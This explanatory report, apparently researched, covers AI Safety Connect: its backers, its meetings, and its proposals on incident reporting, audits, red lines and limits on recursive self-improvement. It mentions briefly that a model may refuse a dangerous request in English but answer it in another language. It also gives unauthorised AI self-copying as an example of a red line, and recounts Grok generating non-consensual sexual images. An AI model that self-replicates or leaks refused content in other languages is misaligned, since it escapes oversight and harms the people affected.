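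Michael Sellitto, who works on policy at Anthropic, wanted companies to warn one another about vulnerabilities and odd model behaviour before they cause serious incidents. But a company that reports a problem early may be giving evidence against itself. Participants discussed safe-harbour rules, which reduce the legal risk of reporting before all the facts are known. Cormann had proposed something similar in New Delhi for companies that report in good faith.

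Safe harbours that are too generous can conflict with Xu's demand for accountability. A rule could protect the act of reporting while leaving the company liable for the harm. Companies would then risk less by reporting quickly, and victims could still seek compensation. But the protection would be limited, because a report might still lead investigators to evidence they could use in court.

Several speakers wanted outsiders to check companies' safety claims. Crampton compared this with financial auditing. Jerry McNerney, a California legislator, described a bill that would set up expert groups to evaluate AI independently, and said the groups needed protection from both government interference and capture by technology companies. Financial auditors face a similar risk of capture, because the company being audited normally pays them and they may hesitate to upset a client. Evaluators also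 need enough access and technical information to judge the evidence themselves.

Countries that buy AI also claimed a say in the rules. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, said that developers who want to sell their products must make them safe, and that smaller countries could combine their markets to insist on it. Finland and Norway were leading a call for mandatory testing, and Finland said that governments had the main duty to protect citizens. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued that countries where people use AI should help set safety requirements instead of just dealing with the consequences. Participants cited the European Union as proof that access to a large market can change how foreign companies behave. They also suggested that insurers could offer better terms to safer companies, as they do in aviation and car manufacturing.

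Open-weight models are harder to control in any of these ways. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and modify it. Speakers said these models lower costs, widen access, allow more inspection and help people who defend computer networks. But a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a dangerous flaw for every user at once, but with open weights it can only publish a new version, and users can keep the old one. An independent evaluation is therefore most useful before release.

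## Who backs AI Safety Connect, what it asks for and what has followed

AISC relies on other organisations for money, speakers and access to officials. Miailhe told the New Delhi audience that none of it would happen without partners.

### Hosts and supporters

The UN missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil co-hosted the September 2025 meeting in New York with the UN Development Programme. An outside group usually needs such a partner to hold an event at UN Headquarters. Electronics Media lists the organisers as TFS, FAR.AI, the Montreal research institute Mila and the "AI Governance Coordination Project", whose relation to AISC is unclear.

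AISC's two co-hosts in New Delhi were the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which lent the event scientific standing, and the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian nonprofit that works with ordinary users. Russell, the association's director, said it had several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. The foundation's director, Osama Manzar, said it had reached 40 million people in 23 years. He also called the foundation an "absentee" co-organiser, so it probably had little part in planning the programme.

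AI Safety Connect named four supporters of its main event there:

- the Minderoo Foundation, which Andrew Forrest founded;
- Sympatico Ventures, which Eileen Donahoe founded and runs;
- the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded;
- AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

AISTOF has raised more than $30 million and committed over 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. There are no public figures for what it or the other supporters gave AISC.

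AISC's legal form, budget and staff size are not public either. Just Security's page on Hodes calls AISC a "Track 1.5 diplomacy organisation". Track 1.5 diplomacy combines official talks between governments (Track 1) with talks between private experts (Track 2), so officials can explore ideas with researchers and company staff without committing their governments.

AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit that planned a 55-minute ministerial session in New Delhi with AISC and Russell's association, asked donors for $60,000 to cover the session and its follow-up. AISC's three events that week were a larger project and probably cost a good deal more, unless partners provided venues and staff for free.

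### The case for meeting before a crisis

The founders argue that companies are spending billions of dollars on more capable AI while work on safety falls behind. ANI quoted Miailhe as saying that safety "is clearly not the priority". The founders also argue that AI's harms cross borders, so no single country or company can contain them. But governments make rules separately and, in the founders' view, meet too rarely for a technology that changes within months. They believe regular meetings would let officials, researchers and companies build trust before a crisis, so that they could respond to it together.

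Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), which appears to be at least partly Hodes's work, gives an example. In December 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, French investigators raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

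The article proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. Governments would also sign agreements to notify one another and to take a minimum level of action under their own laws. The Grok case is better evidence for the duty to act than for the data exchange, because governments had already responded within days but none could compel action abroad.

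The complaint that governments meet too rarely is harder to defend after the summer of 2026. Within about six weeks, G7 leaders met AI executives in France and the UN brought all its members to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). AISC can still argue that those meetings cover too many subjects to spend much time on the gravest risks.

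How much trust can achieve is also uncertain. The London policy institute Chatham House (2026) concluded that the current political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible". It advised states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and work out how to cooperate afterwards. This supports AISC's interest in preparation but suggests that meetings are unlikely to produce firm limits before a crisis.

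A student research team at the Geneva Graduate Institute was more optimistic. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with experts, describes informal diplomacy as a "practical bridge" to binding rules. The team thought cooperation was most feasible on training officials, reporting incidents and agreeing on a common list of risks, because nobody would have to share sensitive technical details. The team collected experts' expectations but did not test whether informal meetings lead to rules.

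The experts rated companies lower than any other group involved in AI governance, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. Ebner and colleagues therefore recommended dealing with the teams that build models instead of relying on companies' policy staff. AISC had already tried something similar in October 2025, with a closed workshop for safety researchers, evaluation specialists and red teamers, who did not have to represent their employers.

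The founders also place much of their hope in middle powers. Donahoe opened the ministerial panel in New Delhi by suggesting that these countries could shape AI through pooled resources, new regulation and access to their markets. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the pursuit of leverage and global governance "unrealistic". He would rather safety advocates helped middle powers use AI well, which he considers more achievable.

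Both sides can find support in the Grok case. National laws made xAI change its product, but only in the countries concerned. That may be enough for a harm that affects local users, but it would do little about a dangerous model being developed in another country, the risk that worries Tallinn most.

### What AISC asked of companies

Hodes's main criticism of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, the voluntary promises that India announced, was that they left companies' most important decisions alone. Testing in many languages is useful because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language. But a company could run all those tests and still release a model that did badly.

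At the end of the industry event on 19 February, Hodes and Miailhe made three requests of the companies, according to ANI:

- work towards shared language on safety, within and between organisations;
- treat governments, including middle powers, as co-authors of standards and not just as consumers of them;
- bring a commitment, a pilot project or a metric to the next conversation.

The request for something concrete is the easiest to check. AISC's next large meeting was in New York in September 2026, and no public account of it names a company that brought any of the three. A company may have done so privately, but then outsiders could not hold it to its word.

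### Red lines and The Future Society

TFS helped organise AISC's 2025 meeting in New York, and the two organisations have since worked together on red lines. The same month as the meeting, campaigners at the UN launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which sought an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Segerie, whose organisation CeSIA helped lead the call, argued that even if countries disagree about what they want from AI, they should agree on "what AI must never do".

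An online copy of a Verge report names TFS and the University of California, Berkeley as the other leaders. This copy is the only available source for TFS's leading role, but the think tank's other work fits the campaign closely. The Future Society (2026) treats red lines and incident monitoring as linked priorities because red lines define which risks are unacceptable, and reports of real incidents help governments refine and enforce those lines. For instance, a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission would be hard to enforce if companies never had to report an attempt.

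One stated aim of AISC's 2025 meeting was to introduce the appeal to officials, and Niki Iliadis, TFS's director of global AI governance, joined Aguirre and Segerie there to discuss it. The October workshop, which AISC organised with CeSIA, covered how to define red lines and verify that companies respect them. In New Delhi, Iliadis and Segerie spoke at another workshop alongside officials from Denmark, Brazil, Japan and Singapore. According to AISC, that workshop was meant to find limits on which countries' positions were already converging.

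The deadline is weeks away, and there is no sign that governments will meet it. On 24 September 2026, AISC, TFS and CeSIA were still urging them to open negotiations. Two days earlier, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not accept a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Other countries could agree on red lines without the United States, but the agreement would then lack the government with the most direct power over many of the leading companies.

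The three organisations set out their demands in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which can then speed up the work further. The signatories want governments to limit RSI until it can happen safely. They argue that companies currently set their own limits and judge whether they have crossed them. The signatories want a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

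They also called for an independent authority that would make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems used only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without the company's permission. Companies would have to report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments would develop an international response, including ways to shut systems down.

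By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed the statement, among them the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and Russell's association. No frontier AI company had signed. In 2025 AISC had described itself as a "neutral convening space", a description that is harder to defend now that it has taken a side, though companies and governments that oppose the demands may still attend.

### The call by Norway and Finland

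Three days earlier, leaders of more than 20 countries had made a similar appeal. They urged binding safety measures for advanced AI and warned that its development could outpace people's ability to control it, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were behind the appeal, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026).

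The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. Two days later, AISC and its partners said more than 27 heads of state and government had signed, so others had probably joined.

AISC had met some of the governments involved. Finland's foreign minister spoke at its New York meeting in 2025, and Dick Schoof spoke in New Delhi as prime minister of the Netherlands, which joined the call. But politicians who accept an invitation to speak about AI safety may well already support stronger rules. There is no record in the available sources of AISC proposing the call, helping to write it or recruiting a signatory. AISC "welcomed" the call in a statement but did not claim any part in it.

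These governments were also hearing about AI from many other people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and President Macron of France wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves. With so many people pressing in the same direction, it would take a draft, a letter or an official's account to show that AISC made a difference. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, an ally of AISC, welcoming the leaders' calls but saying the situation required practical solutions.

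### Whether the meetings produce more than talk

Miailhe said in New Delhi that AISC would soon publish the results of its closed-door discussions there, but there is no sign that it has. Confidentiality need not prevent publication. The Future Society held closed dialogues at its Athens Roundtable in December 2025 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. It transcribed the discussions, removed the names and published an analysis about two months later.

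AI Safety Asia also set clearer targets for its New Delhi session. It wanted governments or institutions to help develop three or four proposals, at least one backed by a senior decision-maker. It promised attendees a memo within ten working days. AISC has no comparable public targets, which makes it hard to tell whether its meetings have succeeded.

Telangana's IT minister came closest to making a commitment at an AISC meeting when he announced that his state would be a "regulatory co-builder" alongside initiatives like AISC, but he did not explain what the state would do. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo named AISC, along with the OECD and Russell's association, among the international efforts that countries "can't do away without". Her praise carries some weight because Singapore has to choose where to send its officials, but its UN mission had also co-hosted an AISC meeting.

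In a short introduction to his essay *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, Hodes himself asks whether the growing number of summits and declarations is building anything durable. The *Just Security* article responds to people who dismiss such forums as "talk shops", conceding that dialogue alone solves nothing but arguing that without trusted channels, governments will keep watching harms unfold with no way to respond together.

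That reply is reasonable but hard to test. A phone call between two officials who met at AISC could help contain an incident without the public ever hearing of it, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the meetings failed. But the founders criticise companies for asking outsiders to trust safety decisions they cannot check, and they are asking for the same kind of trust themselves.

Some speakers at AISC meetings have ties to its supporters, which raises a separate question about who shapes the agenda. Donahoe, whose firm supported the New Delhi events, moderated the ministerial panel, and Tallinn, whose institute also supported them, sat on it. Forrest and Aguirre, also tied to supporters, had prominent speaking roles at AISC meetings. Paul Triolo of DGA Group, which co-organised the industry event, moderated its panel on national rules.

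None of this shows that a supporter or company dictated the programme, and no available source accuses one of doing so. Experts on AI risk often work for the organisations that fund the field. The 2026 statement is evidence against control by the companies, since its demands would take away their power to decide what auditors examine and publish. Those demands are much closer to those of the Future of Life Institute, which signed the statement and has campaigned for stricter limits on advanced AI. The institute's support may have influenced AISC, or it may have backed AISC because the two already agreed.
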